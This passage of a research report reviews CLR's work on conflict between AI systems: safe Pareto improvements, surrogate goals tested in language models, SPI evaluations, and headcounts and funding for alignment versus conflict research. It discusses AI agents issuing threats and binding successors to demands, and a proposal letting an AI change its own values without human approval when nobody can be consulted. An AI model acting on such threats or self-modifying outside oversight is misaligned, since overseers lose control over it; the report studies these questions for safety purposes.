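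Sauerberg and Oesterheld also consider adding an outsider who is willing to bet. In a Chicken game with the original payoffs and no option to concede, Ada and Ben can promise always to swerve in reality and to settle up in money according to the moves they wrote down. If both wrote "dare", they pay the outsider 24 between them, which leaves each with −9, as if they had crashed. An outsider who expects each of them to write "dare" one time in six should pay up to two thirds of a unit for this contract. Ada and Ben split that payment in advance, so both are better off whatever happens. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that some improvement of this kind exists essentially whenever the players' interests are not completely opposed. The theorem requires an outsider who will pay something for the contract and cannot influence play, and players who make no other commitments before they sell it.

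To see how often other kinds of SPI are available, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three moves per player to nine. Token games with payments between the players produced SPIs substantially more often than earlier methods, and the gains were larger. Because the games were random, these results don't show how often real disputes between AI systems would have the structure these SPIs require.

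Payments also tended to make it harder to agree on which SPI to use, a second bargaining problem that Oesterheld and Conitzer had called the SPI selection problem. Oesterheld has also pointed out that the theorem compares the new game only with the original one, so it doesn't show that the SPI is better than other options an owner may have, such as sending a more aggressive delegate. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the concept beyond delegation to anyone who has to choose which game other people will play without knowing how they would play it.

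### What the agents must be able to verify

Advanced AI systems might show each other their code, or appoint successors whose instructions others can audit. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), DiGiovanni, Clifton and Nicolas Macé study players who assign probabilities to outcomes and submit programs that can respond to each other. In this setting, a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a rule that converts whatever programs the players would have chosen into ones that leave everyone at least as well off.

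Their main construction is renegotiation. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, illustrates it with two agents that negotiate over the goals of a successor AI. One demands a 50 per cent share. The other demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if it does not get it. With renegotiation programs, both make the same demands, but when the demands clash, each proposes that they fight for control without doomsday devices. Since the proposals match, they do that instead. In a related version, they agree to honour the result of a simulated war. DiGiovanni mentions single combat between champions as a historical precedent, though he notes important differences.

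An agent might still refuse to take part, for fear that its opponent will demand more once a failed negotiation does less damage. The opponent might also stay out of the scheme and bargain harder against those who joined, or insist on a different SPI. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé gave conditions under which each agent prefers to take part anyway, and under which neither ends up worse off than if it had given in completely. If the shares in the example measure what each agent gets, giving in would leave the first agent with 20 and the second with 50. The fallback leaves them with at least those amounts, whereas the doomsday device might leave them with nothing. An agent does not reward its opponent for causing a breakdown if it offers only fallbacks that are no better for the opponent than complete victory.

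The conditions are strict:

- Each agent must be able to check what the other's program does, and also what it would have done against a different program. Otherwise it cannot tell whether the opponent demanded 80 per cent only because a fallback was on offer.
- The agents must choose their programs independently of each other. Unpublished work at CLR suggests that the main argument may survive without this.
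- Neither agent may expect an opponent that stays out of the scheme to bargain harder against those who take part.

Nobody has shown how to reliably check a large neural network's response to another program, though this is easy for a ten-line program. DiGiovanni asks whether surrogate goals could avoid this problem, since an opponent might only need to verify that the AI has the extra goal and that its owner has really handed over the decision. He also says that one of the published algorithms needs reworking because it offers a fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

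Researchers also disagree about what an agent must promise about its own demands. One proposal requires it to make the same demand whether or not its opponent joins the SPI. A stricter one requires it to demand what it would have demanded had it known beforehand that the opponent would not join. An agent that always demands 60 per cent satisfies the weaker rule, but it breaks the stricter one if it would have asked for only 50 without the prospect of a safety net. The promise matters because, as in the mining example, owners can lose everything they gained if they choose tougher delegates when failure becomes less harmful. CLR has not yet settled which rule is necessary.

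### Learning agents with different ideas of fairness

Besides theory, CLR's researchers studied AI systems that learn to bargain. In 2020 Clifton described equilibrium and prior selection problems. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone, and many games have several. Systems that different companies train separately may each learn a sensible strategy, but from different equilibria. They may also start with different beliefs, or priors. Suppose two systems contest something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. If one puts its chance of winning at 70 per cent and the other puts its own at 60 per cent, they expect 60 and 50 from fighting, and no division of 100 satisfies both. If they agreed on the odds, their expectations would add up to 80, leaving 20 to share.

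Julian Stastny and colleagues, including Clifton, tested a related failure in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021). Earlier experiments on cooperation between learning agents had mostly used games with one obvious cooperative outcome. In a game with more than one, a plan might give two agents 6 and 2 while another gives them 3 each. An agent that maximises the total will insist on the first plan, and an agent that cares about equality will insist on the second. Each may mistake the other's refusal for cheating and punish it, so that both do worse than under either plan.

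Stastny and colleagues paired separately trained agents in small repeated games of this type. Learning methods that normally produce cooperation tended to break down when the agents had different standards of fairness. Agents that could switch to the other side's standard cooperated significantly more, but some failures remained, because an agent that readily accepts other standards is easier to exploit. The result supports Clifton's diagnosis in toy environments and suggests a limit to what better training of a single agent can achieve.

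In his beginner's guide, DiGiovanni repeated CLR's 2020 conclusion that developers could prevent some of these failures by coordinating. Part of the remedy therefore depends on managers and governments, however good the technical work is.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) later came to doubt some of the concepts behind this research. A 2026 post summarised on its *Research* page describes the common assumption that agents play an equilibrium as confused and as an obstacle to work on SPIs. It recommends that researchers put constraints on agents' beliefs and analyse the expected consequences of their choices. Revising the foundations can be a sign of progress, but it also means that six years of work had not produced a settled theory for engineers to apply.

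### Would capable AI systems avoid conflict on their own?

The most serious doubt about tractability came from within the group. Conflict destroys things both sides want. Systems intelligent enough to be dangerous should notice this, and might invent better bargaining methods than human researchers could give them. In 2022 Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni published a sequence of posts, beginning with *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broadly human-level abilities or better.) They argued that early technical work matters only under certain conditions.

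Work on AI conflict makes a difference only if two conditions hold. First, without that work, capable systems would either fail to avoid conflicts that are costly by their own standards or get into conflicts that are terrible for people but not costly by those standards. Second, the work must add something to alignment, either because aligned systems would still get into conflicts that their owners would not endorse, or because developers can make a system less prone to conflict even if they fail to align it.

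High intelligence weakens some of Fearon's causes of war. A system that can prove what it knows has less trouble with private information, and one that can show its code can make promises that others believe. But the same abilities make possible the rush to commit that Clifton had described. In DiGiovanni's 2026 agenda, two AIs each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of a resource, and each learns what the other has done only when it is too late. They could have promised to back down if the demands clashed, but even highly intelligent systems might not, because each might fear that a rival who knew about the promise would demand more.

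An AI system might also not be averse to conflict if training gave it the vengeful or malevolent tendencies that worried Clifton, Althaus and Baumann. Better bargaining theory would do little about that, which is one reason to study AI systems' motivations as well as how they negotiate.

Even an aligned system may have to act when it cannot consult anyone, or may have inherited commitments from careless owners. If alignment fails, the outcome depends on whether developers can still influence how the system bargains. The guide is fairly optimistic that they can. Getting the probability of misalignment close to zero may require fundamental changes in how people build AI, whereas reducing s-risks may need only coarse steering of a system's preferences and of early decisions that shape later ones. DiGiovanni adds the condition that these smaller problems must be difficult or obscure enough that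 nobody else would solve them anyway.

It is hard to find a problem that is easy enough for a handful of people to make progress on now, but hard enough that far more capable systems will not solve it later. The best candidates involve mistakes that even those systems could not reverse. By 2026, DiGiovanni accepted that AI systems would probably use SPIs without CLR's help, but thought this was not overwhelmingly likely.

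Suppose, with invented numbers, that conflicts an SPI could prevent would occur in 10 per cent of futures if nobody used SPIs, and that AI systems would adopt SPIs unaided in four fifths of those cases. Complete success by CLR would then lower the risk by 2 percentage points instead of 10. That could still be worth a great deal, but the argument would depend more on how bad the conflicts were and less on how elegant the solution is.

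### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues ran what they believed were the first experiments on surrogate goals, in work partly funded by CLR. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one scenario, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy an entry in its directory. One version has the company threaten to spend money spreading rumours about the restaurant, and the other has it threaten to burn the same amount of its own money. If the surrogate goal works, the model gives in to the second threat as often as it would normally give in to the first. The researchers sampled 20 answers per scenario to estimate how often the model gave in.

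They compared four methods:

- A prompt that explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one.
- A three-step procedure in which the model decides whether a threat is a surrogate threat, translates it into the ordinary threat it replaces, and then responds to the translation. Each step takes place in a separate conversation, so the model that responds never learns that the original threat was harmless.
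- The same procedure with extra training for the translation step.
- Fine-tuning, which means further training of the model itself on examples of the desired responses.

Fine-tuning matched the normal responses most closely, the three-step procedure did almost as well, and the simple prompt did much worse. GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios gave usable results for the three-step method.

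The researchers also checked for side effects in 1,216 situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat. An agent that took the surrogate goal too literally might, for instance, campaign against artists who burn banknotes. By the researchers' rough conversion of their error measure, the three-step procedure changed the models' behaviour by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model, and fine-tuning changed it by about 9. The simple prompt changed it by a little over 5 points if the model reasoned before answering and by more than 10 if it did not. The simple prompt also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on tests of general ability, mostly because the model refused more questions.

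These results bear directly on Oesterheld and Conitzer's assumption that delegates would treat equivalent games alike. Telling a language model to do so was not enough, but its developers could get close with more careful methods. This is encouraging about one half of the problem, since it suggests that a developer could install a surrogate goal without much damage to the rest of the model's behaviour.

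The experiments did not test whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to the harmless threat. The models could only give in or refuse, but real targets can also retaliate, call the police or run advertisements of their own. With those options, it is much less obvious what counts as responding to a surrogate threat in the same way as to an ordinary one. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents extract from an agent with each kind of threat.

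The experiment was also awkward to set up. Some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats, which makes a surrogate goal trivial to install, so the team wrote prompts that produced more varied behaviour. Models also gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 baking pineapple pizzas, and needed instructions not to. The team did the fine-tuning in April 2024 on GPT-3.5, which was far behind the leading systems by the time the paper came out. The findings show that the method can work in written scenarios, but provide little evidence of how current AI agents respond to real threats.

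### The 2026 agenda and its first evaluation

By the end of 2025, according to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had begun to draft policies that AI companies could adopt to make SPIs more likely. In February 2026 it discussed such proposals at a workshop, where the outside participants stressed that the concepts needed more work and that CLR should look for clearly bad behaviour in existing models. DiGiovanni's agenda followed in April.

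DiGiovanni's central worry is that people or early AI systems will rule out SPIs by accident. For example, a developer might forbid its AI ever to change its values without human approval, which looks like a sensible precaution against misalignment. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone, the surviving AI could never adopt a surrogate goal, because nobody would be left to approve it. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult people. He thinks this would add little risk of misalignment, though developers might reasonably hesitate to give an AI any permission to change its own values.

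Under the agenda, CLR planned to test whether current models support commitments that rule out SPIs, to study when agents would choose SPIs and explain the findings to AI companies, and to prepare for AI systems that can do some of the research themselves. As part of that preparation, it began building a benchmark of how well models reason about SPIs. DiGiovanni had found current models mostly poor at this, though useful for some tasks.

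The tests check for failures such as recommending an irreversible commitment without considering alternatives, overlooking an SPI where one is clearly advisable, or rejecting one because the model has misunderstood the other side's incentives. DiGiovanni wanted to begin with simple conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents that appoint agents of their own. He also wanted to see whether giving a model reading material on SPIs would be enough to improve its behaviour.

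By mid-2026, CLR had posted a brief report on its first evaluation, which tested whether models were willing to make commitments that unwisely rule out SPIs (Center on Long-Term Risk, *Summer Update 2026*, 2026). In *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, DiGiovanni (2026) then described how he wanted to extend the work and what he would count as a clear failure. He expected clear failures in perhaps only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and was unsure how much the behaviour of current models would reveal about future ones. If the results were uninformative, CLR would put more effort into the other two parts of the agenda.

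In its update, CLR blamed slow progress on its "very limited capacity" for this work. From the outside, it is hard to tell a shortage of researchers from an intractable problem, since both leave questions open for years. Neither the 2025 review nor the 2026 update reports that an AI company has adopted surrogate goals or SPIs.

### How the work could backfire

Clifton had warned in 2020 that better theories of commitment might make threats more effective. SPIs partly answer this worry. Higher demands would make conflict more likely and lower ones would expose agents to exploitation, so an SPI avoids both problems if agents make the same demands as before. DiGiovanni adds "all else equal", because agents who expect an SPI to protect them may raise their demands beforehand. For the same reason, CLR spent part of 2025 studying when efforts to promote SPIs might undermine them.

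Training a model to behave well in negotiations could also change it in unintended ways. This is partly why DiGiovanni looks for narrow failures of reasoning rather than trying to reshape how models bargain overall. He planned to keep the research benchmark within CLR by default, because companies could use it as a training target and advance AI reasoning in general.

His beginner's guide discusses similar risks in other work on s-risks. Persuading people to care about more kinds of minds could lead a future civilisation to create more of them, some with miserable lives. It could also make a near miss worse if the AI mistakenly harmed the minds it had learned to value. Measures aimed at a specific mechanism are generally less likely to backfire, because they affect fewer things, but more likely to achieve nothing if the researchers have misunderstood that mechanism. Conflict work is targeted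 in this way, so a mistake in the theory of bargaining could waste most of the effort.

Waiting until the theory is complete is also risky. DiGiovanni thinks surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before it makes other bargaining commitments. An owner that settles on tough demands and then adopts a surrogate goal has chosen those demands already knowing that it would not suffer if the other side carried out its threats. The other side then has good reason to refuse the arrangement.

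## 2020 to 2026: how many people worked on alignment, and who else took up conflict

CLR called conflict work neglected without saying how many people were working on conflict or on alignment. Others have since tried to count them. Their estimates for a single year can differ by a factor of three, but they show roughly how wide the gap between the two fields was and how it changed.

### Counting the researchers

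Stephen McAleese made the most detailed counts. For *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), he listed organisations that try to reduce existential risk from advanced AI and estimated how many full-time researchers each had, using staff pages, publications, LinkedIn and information from people who worked there. His totals were 277 technical researchers and 86 people working on governance and other non-technical questions. The non-technical group included 5 researchers at CLR. His *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted 604 technical and about 500 non-technical staff, with CLR still at 5.

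Technical AI safety is broader than alignment. About 100 of the 604 worked at three organisations that mainly test models, and others worked on protecting models against attack. McAleese also collected earlier estimates of about 30 technical researchers in 2017, from Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, and about 50 in 2020, from an article in Vox.

The table compares these figures with CLR alone, and then with a wider group that also includes labs studying safety among several AI systems. The wider group's 2022 figure includes the 3 researchers McAleese counted at the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon University. Its 2025 figure includes 8 people working with the lab's head, Vincent Conitzer, and 3 at a new organisation called Softmax. The technical column excludes these people so that nobody is counted twice.

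| Year | Technical AI safety | CLR | CLR and multi-agent labs | Technical researchers per person at CLR | Per person in the wider group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 50 | about 10 | about 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 2022 | 274 | 5 | 8 | 55 | 34 |
| 2025 | 593 | 5 | 16 | 119 | 37 |

The 10 people at CLR in 2020 include grantmakers and operations staff. If half of them were researchers, the ratio was 10 to 1.

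Between 2022 and 2025, the gap between alignment and conflict work more than doubled if only CLR counts as conflict work. It hardly changed if the multi-agent labs count too, because they grew about as fast as the rest of the field. The jump between 2020 and 2022 is harder to interpret because different people made the two estimates. Todd still put the number of technical researchers at only about 100 in 2022, based on ten groups of about ten people each.

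If returns in both fields are logarithmic, as in the worked case at the start of this report, someone who gave alignment 20 times the weight of conflict should have chosen alignment in 2020, when it had 5 to 10 times as many people. By 2025 the same person should have chosen conflict, even if the multi-agent labs are counted as conflict work. The neglectedness argument was therefore weaker when CLR relied on it than it later became.

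The argument looks weaker when we consider why CLR's number did not grow, even though CLR had planned for 13.7 staff in 2021 and wanted to build a field. Other researchers may have considered the topic and passed it over because they doubted either its importance or the chance of progress, which could explain why it still had five people after the neighbouring field had doubled in size. Even five is probably too many for conflict alone in 2025, since some of CLR's researchers had by then turned to studying the personas of single models.

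### How far to trust the numbers

In 2022 McAleese estimated that there were between 99 and 558 technical researchers, and between 5 and 10 at CLR, so the ratio could be anywhere from about 10 to 112. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk* reports that 80,000 Hours revised its own estimate to about 400 people in January 2023, with a 90 per cent interval from 200 to 1,000. That total is close to McAleese's, and about three quarters of the 400 did technical research.

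Most criticism of McAleese's 2025 count was that it was too low. He based his figures on team pages, LinkedIn and published work, then made what he calls an intuitive guess. One reader believed that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people; McAleese had put it at 30. Another noticed that each new version of the count also raised the figures for past years, and suggested that the current one might be 50 to 100 per cent too low. Part of the rise in past figures occurs because the 2025 model gives every organisation its present size back to its founding, so Google DeepMind appears with 30 safety researchers in 2010.

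McAleese also conceded that he was really counting the staff of AI safety organisations. He leaves out, for example, a language-model researcher who spends half the week on alignment methods. The same problem affects conflict work, because his tables omit game theorists and economists who study bargaining without mentioning AI. Counting indirect contributors would enlarge both fields, and it is hard to say which would grow more.

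The gap is smaller if we count everyone working on s-risks. In *S-risks*, a profile for 80,000 Hours, Hilton (2022) thought that fewer than 50 people worldwide were working explicitly to reduce them. McAleese's total for that year was 363 AI safety researchers, or at least seven for each person working on s-risks. *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?*, a LessWrong post, guesses that the ratio is ten to one. But s-risks also include the suffering of wild animals and digital minds, so these figures are weak evidence of how many people studied threats.

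McAleese's work also raises the question of whether headcounts matter in the way the neglectedness argument assumes. He modelled research output with Lotka's law, under which the number of people who publish X articles is C/Xⁿ, where C is the number who publish exactly one. For the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, an n of 2.3 fitted best, so if 80 people write one post, about 16 write two and about 6 write three. Doubling C doubles the total number of posts. If the value of research grew in the same way, an extra person would add as much to a field of 600 as to a field of 5, and neglectedness would be no reason to prefer the smaller one.

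But the doubling is built into the formula, because C multiplies every term. McAleese fitted the law to a single period and did not test whether output kept pace as the forum grew. He also warned that more posts need not mean faster progress, which depends on whether researchers can split a problem into parts and work on them at the same time.

### What the field spent

AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates that organisations explicitly working to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence spent $1.75 million in 2014, almost all of it at MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and about $6.6 million in 2016. Its forecast for 2017, labelled a very loose guess, was $10.5 million. At the end of 2016 MIRI had the largest technical group, with seven research fellows, and Google DeepMind had three or four full-time equivalents.

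*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites later estimates from 80,000 Hours, which put spending by effective altruists at about $40 million in 2019, and from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put spending on reducing AI risk at between $10 million and $50 million in 2020. Ord's estimate is roughly 10 to 50 times CLR's 2020 budget of just under $1 million, a wider gap than the one in number of people.

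The overview puts AI safety funding in 2023 at roughly $120 million. About $46 million came from Open Philanthropy, $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $4 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. Four AI companies contributed about $32 million, an estimate based on multiplying the size of their safety teams by typical salaries and doubling the result to cover other costs. Academic research added perhaps $11 million, though some of that came from Open Philanthropy. Grants for AI safety reached several hundred million dollars a year by 2025.

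Spending probably grew more than effort did. AI Impacts noted that a researcher who moved from a poorly funded non-profit to OpenAI would appear to cost about ten times as much, whether or not the work improved. Several key researchers made such moves in 2016.

### Was alignment neglected too?

These figures also support the view that alignment itself was badly short of researchers. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* estimates that a few thousand people now work on major risks from AI, not all of them on AI systems that seek power. It notes that the Nature Conservancy, one environmental charity among many, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees. Todd compared his figure of 100 safety researchers with more than 100,000 people working to make AI more capable. McAleese thought 100,000 was much too high because he would count only researchers who advance the state of the art, but he agreed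 that these almost certainly outnumbered safety researchers.

Growth in the safety field may not have closed that gap. McAleese's 2025 data fit growth of 21 per cent a year in technical safety staff, and a reader replied that the number of capabilities researchers seemed to be growing by 30 to 40 per cent. If capabilities staff grew by 35 per cent a year, the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers would fall to less than 60 per cent of its starting value in five years. If the amount of alignment work needed grows with capabilities, alignment can become more neglected even as its headcount rises.

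McAleese compared AI safety with other large technical projects, using figures he got from ChatGPT with web search. The Human Genome Project involved about 3,000 researchers, and the ITER fusion experiment employs about 2,000 engineers and scientists. He concluded that a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on a major technical problem. Another reader thought it much worse to have too few people than too many. By McAleese's count, technical AI safety in 2025 had between a fifth and a third as many people as either project.

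This undermines the picture of alignment as a crowded field whose easy discoveries had already been made. It doesn't make alignment a better choice than conflict, which had even fewer people. But alignment was also young, with about 50 researchers in 2020, and Cotton-Barratt, who proposed the logarithmic rule, had warned that it should fail at the very start of a field. He cited a square-root rule for young fields. Under that rule, if alignment had 5 times as many researchers as conflict, conflict was the better choice only if alignment had less than about 2.2 times its weight. If alignment had 10 times as many, the threshold was about 3.2. Given their values, CLR's researchers could well have believed that alignment's weight was below these thresholds, but few people concerned mainly with extinction would have agreed.

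The LessWrong post on AI hell calls alignment "critically neglected" and s-risk work even more neglected. It favors recruiting people from outside both fields over having alignment researchers switch to s-risk work. Alignment would then lose no researchers, though each recruit would still have to choose between the two fields.

### Cooperative AI and the donors behind it

In 2021, Clifton noticed that other people were starting to write agendas on cooperation. The most influential came from Allan Dafoe, whose earlier agenda on AI governance Clifton had cited, and a group of co-authors who worked in deep learning. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, an extended abstract published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), they observed that AI research had concentrated on making individual systems more intelligent, and called for more work on how groups of people and machines can cooperate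 to solve their problems.

They defined cooperative AI as research that tries to help individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. They wanted a precise definition because they feared that the term would otherwise swallow neighbouring ideas such as alignment and trustworthy AI. The paper organises the research around four abilities:

- understanding other agents' beliefs, incentives and capabilities
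- communicating with them in spite of mistrust and deception
- making commitments, so that nobody gains by breaking an agreement
- building institutions, from informal norms to legal systems

Much of the earlier research had looked at cases in which everyone wants the same thing. Dafoe and his co-authors also wanted work on mixed-motive cases, where the parties' interests partly conflict and trust and commitment become difficult. Clifton's agenda covers these cases.

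GovAI credits the paper with the creation of the $15 million Cooperative AI Foundation. The Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR), a Swiss non-profit, committed the money in May 2021, according to the EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures* entry. That September, CERR committed another $3 million to Carnegie Mellon to help establish Conitzer's lab. CERR took the name Polaris Ventures in July 2022, when it had around $200 million in assets.

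CERR came out of the suffering-focused groups. David Althaus, who co-wrote the 2016 essay on astronomical suffering, was one of its founders, and all its staff had worked for CLR or its predecessors. It now calls itself Macroscopic Ventures, and the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* entry lists its main concerns as existential risks from conflict, catastrophic misuse of AI by malevolent or fanatical people, and the welfare of AI systems. It gave around $30 million in grants in 2025, including to causes other than conflict, and past recipients include CLR. It was also an early investor in Anthropic.

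The size of these donations is relevant to who caused the growth. The $15 million for the foundation was about eight times CLR's 2021 budget, and more than the whole AI safety field had been expected to spend in 2017. In McAleese's 2025 count, 13 of the 16 people in the wider conflict group worked at CLR or with Conitzer, whose lab CERR had helped establish. Some of the ideas came from the same circle, since Conitzer had developed safe Pareto improvements with Oesterheld.

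The figure of 13 people is an upper limit on what the suffering-focused groups achieved. Conitzer was an established computer scientist who would have led a research group anyway, and Dafoe and his co-authors wrote their paper before the foundation existed. CERR's money probably made the field grow earlier and larger than it otherwise would have, but the subject already existed. CLR had also found it hard to spend its own grant fund because there were too few people to support. Paying established academics solved that problem, but it left much of the choice of topics to people who did not necessarily share the donors' values.

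Donors close to CLR helped to reduce the neglect of AI conflict that had justified CLR's choice to work on it. Their grants show that people who don't share CLR's values may still do the work if someone pays for it.

### Critch's route from extinction to many agents

Andrew Critch and David Krueger came to a similar subject through concern about AI causing human extinction rather than concern about suffering. Their 2020 research agenda, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, is organised around how people delegate tasks to AI systems. It starts with one person and one system and extends to many people and many systems.

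Later that year Critch explained why he thought alignment was not enough. Alignment research tends to study one person and one AI system, whereas avoiding extinction means managing a world with many of both. He worried that alignment researchers took too little notice of this, much as they complained that researchers who made AI more useful took too little notice of alignment. He then rated areas of research on how much they taught the people who worked on them, how neglected they were and how far they helped to prevent extinction. His scores for the last of these, out of ten, were:

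| Area | Score |
|---|---|
| Learning people's preferences | 1 |
| Reliable behaviour in unfamiliar conditions | 1 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 |
| Agent foundations, the theory of rational agents | 3 |
| Avoiding side effects | 4 |
| Fairness | 6 |
| Interaction between people and robots | 6 |
| Computational social choice, the study of collective decisions | 7 |
| Accountability | 8 |
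| Interpretability, or understanding how a model works inside | 8 |

The bottom two scores reflect Critch's expectation that companies would pay for this research without help from people worried about extinction, because they need products that understand what customers want and behave reliably. Baumann had reasoned the same way in 2018, when he predicted commercial pressure towards alignment.

Critch's ranking supports CLR less than it first seems to. In 2020, CLR planned to build its field with game theory and multi-agent reinforcement learning. Critch gave multi-agent reinforcement learning 2 out of 10, because the research usually involves no people and its main use seemed to be deploying fleets of agents that might endanger humanity. He thought it might produce cooperative agents, but he saw risks even in that. He considered agent foundations useful in places but easy to misuse, since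 anyone can exploit a better understanding of how agents interact. Clifton had raised much the same worry about his own agenda.

Critch wanted researchers to predict what societies would demand of AI and to show that the demands were technically possible, so that they could become legal or professional standards. This programme is meant for governing many AI systems, and it barely addresses what happens when one of them makes a threat. A person worried about extinction can agree with CLR that relations between AI systems matter and still avoid most of the research CLR chose.

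Rohin Shah, who had thought CLR's agenda was a poor choice for most people, was also unconvinced by Critch. He put the chance of a catastrophic alignment failure at about 10 per cent if nobody made a special effort to prevent it. His estimate was that low because, like Critch, he believed companies had strong incentives to prevent such a failure. But he was more optimistic than Critch about how well existing institutions would handle governance, so he still thought alignment work had more to add. Counting researchers cannot settle their disagreement about which problems society would solve without special effort.

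### How much cooperative AI is about threats

Better cooperation should prevent some threats from being carried out, because a system that can reach a settlement has less reason to make them. Only part of cooperative AI deals with the narrower task of reducing threats directly. Dafoe and his co-authors list translation software, reputation systems and methods for group decisions among the tools they would like to see, and give driving on motorways and scheduling meetings as everyday examples of cooperation. They address threats most clearly when they discuss the research's possible harms. They warn in the abstract that people can use cooperative skill to exclude others, and that some of the abilities it requires are closely related to coercion.

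Commitment shows the difficulty, because the same techniques can bind a system to a promise or to a threat. The abstract recommends studying such downsides but does not make them the main subject, whereas CLR's researchers began with them.

The foundation has since looked at a broader range of dangers. Its 2025 report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, identifies three ways groups of AI systems can fail. In miscoordination, they want the same outcome but don't reach it. Conflict arises when their goals differ, and collusion is cooperation that harms other people, such as price-fixing. The report also lists seven risk factors, including Fearon's two main causes of war (commitment problems and information that only one side has).

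Its funding has widened in the same way. In *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, the Cooperative AI Foundation cites Hammond and colleagues to argue that making individual models safe and aligned is not enough. It asks for research on behaviour that emerges in large groups of agents, infrastructure for trustworthy dealings between them, and ways of monitoring networks of systems. The foundation expects market forces to solve some of these problems and wants to fund the ones that would otherwise "fall through the gaps", which applies the argument from neglectedness to a much larger subject.

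An agent that buys goods for its owner has to deal with other agents every day, so companies and academics have obvious reasons to study trust and monitoring. They have less reason to study how AI systems that don't yet exist might use threats to exploit someone's compassion. In the table's wider group, the people most likely to have worked on such threats are the 5 at CLR and some of those around Conitzer.

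A writer known as Diffractor also did relevant research, on threat-resistant bargaining. A commenter on the LessWrong post called it the most important s-risk-related work they had ever seen, but admitted they had not evaluated it thoroughly. Another participant had never come across it. McAleese's method starts with organisations, so it would easily miss a contribution like this.

### Do other people underweight the worst outcomes?

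If the argument from values is right, people outside the suffering-focused groups will do little about outcomes worse than extinction. Hilton's profile is unusually explicit about why 80,000 Hours did not put these outcomes first. He guessed that they were much less likely than extinction, and gave this as part of the reason for focusing on extinction. The difference he describes is more about probability than about how bad suffering is.

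But the judgement about probability was weak by his own account. He wrote that research on s-risks was so neglected that it was hard to know how likely s-risks were. A low estimate therefore discouraged people from doing the research that might have changed it. Careful study could just as well have confirmed the estimate, but a small amount of research would still have been worth more than the estimate alone suggested. 80,000 Hours did say that research on how to reduce these risks might be particularly important, and put the subject in its "sometimes recommended" class.

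The low estimate also depends on how s-risks are defined. It applied only to futures so bad that extinction would be better, but Hilton's opening description defines s-risks by comparison with suffering on Earth so far. He thought the future would very likely contain at least some suffering, potentially vastly more than has ever existed on Earth, so some s-risks might be quite probable under that definition.

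The LessWrong post gives a far higher figure, an overall range of 0.1 to 10 per cent. It puts the chance of a world with several competing AI powers at perhaps 90 per cent, and s-risks at 1 to 10 per cent of that. It offers no evidence for the 1 to 10 per cent, which determines the result. It also gives suffering extreme weight, with one second of the worst suffering offset only by about ten years of bliss. That is a ratio of 1 to 300 million, whereas Gloor drew the line between upside-focused and downside-focused views at 1 to 100 or 1 to 1,000.

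Some replies supported Althaus and Gloor's 2016 explanation that people avoid thinking about horrors. One person described psychological trauma related to pain, said that thinking about s-risks for long was frightening, and guessed that a few alignment researchers might stay away for similar reasons. Another wrote that they considered s-risks only when those risks were widespread enough to be existential. Both reasons clearly exist, but there are too few comments to tell which is more common.

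80,000 Hours lists cooperative AI near the end of its guide to technical work on power-seeking AI, among "other technical safety work that might be useful". Its reason is that AI systems trained to cooperate will not take power even if their goals conflict with ours. This treats cooperation as a further safeguard against loss of control, which does not cover one obedient system carrying out a threat against another.

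The AI companies' safety rules have a similar gap. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, set thresholds for biological and chemical abilities, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 also covered harmful manipulation and systems that might undermine human control. Neither framework had a threshold for how readily a system makes threats or how it responds to them.

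Rules of this kind would catch some dangerous threateners, because a system able to extort a government would probably cross the threshold for cyberattacks first. They would be much less likely to catch a system like B in the ransom example, because a developer who tested it alone for dangerous abilities would find nothing worrying.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an international expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. A threat that an aligned system makes on its owner's orders could count as malicious use. A failed negotiation between two aligned systems is harder to place, because neither owner has to be malicious and neither system has malfunctioned.

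Anyone who wants such cases on the agenda will find it easier to get companies to test how their systems handle threats than to get them to plan for outcomes worse than extinction. Companies might add the tests simply because customers do not want agents that others can extort, and nobody would have to change their values for that. Judging by Hilton's reasoning, evidence about the probability of outcomes worse than extinction would persuade companies more than another statement of how bad such outcomes are.

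## 2023 to 2026: who is best placed to do the work, and CLR's turn to single models

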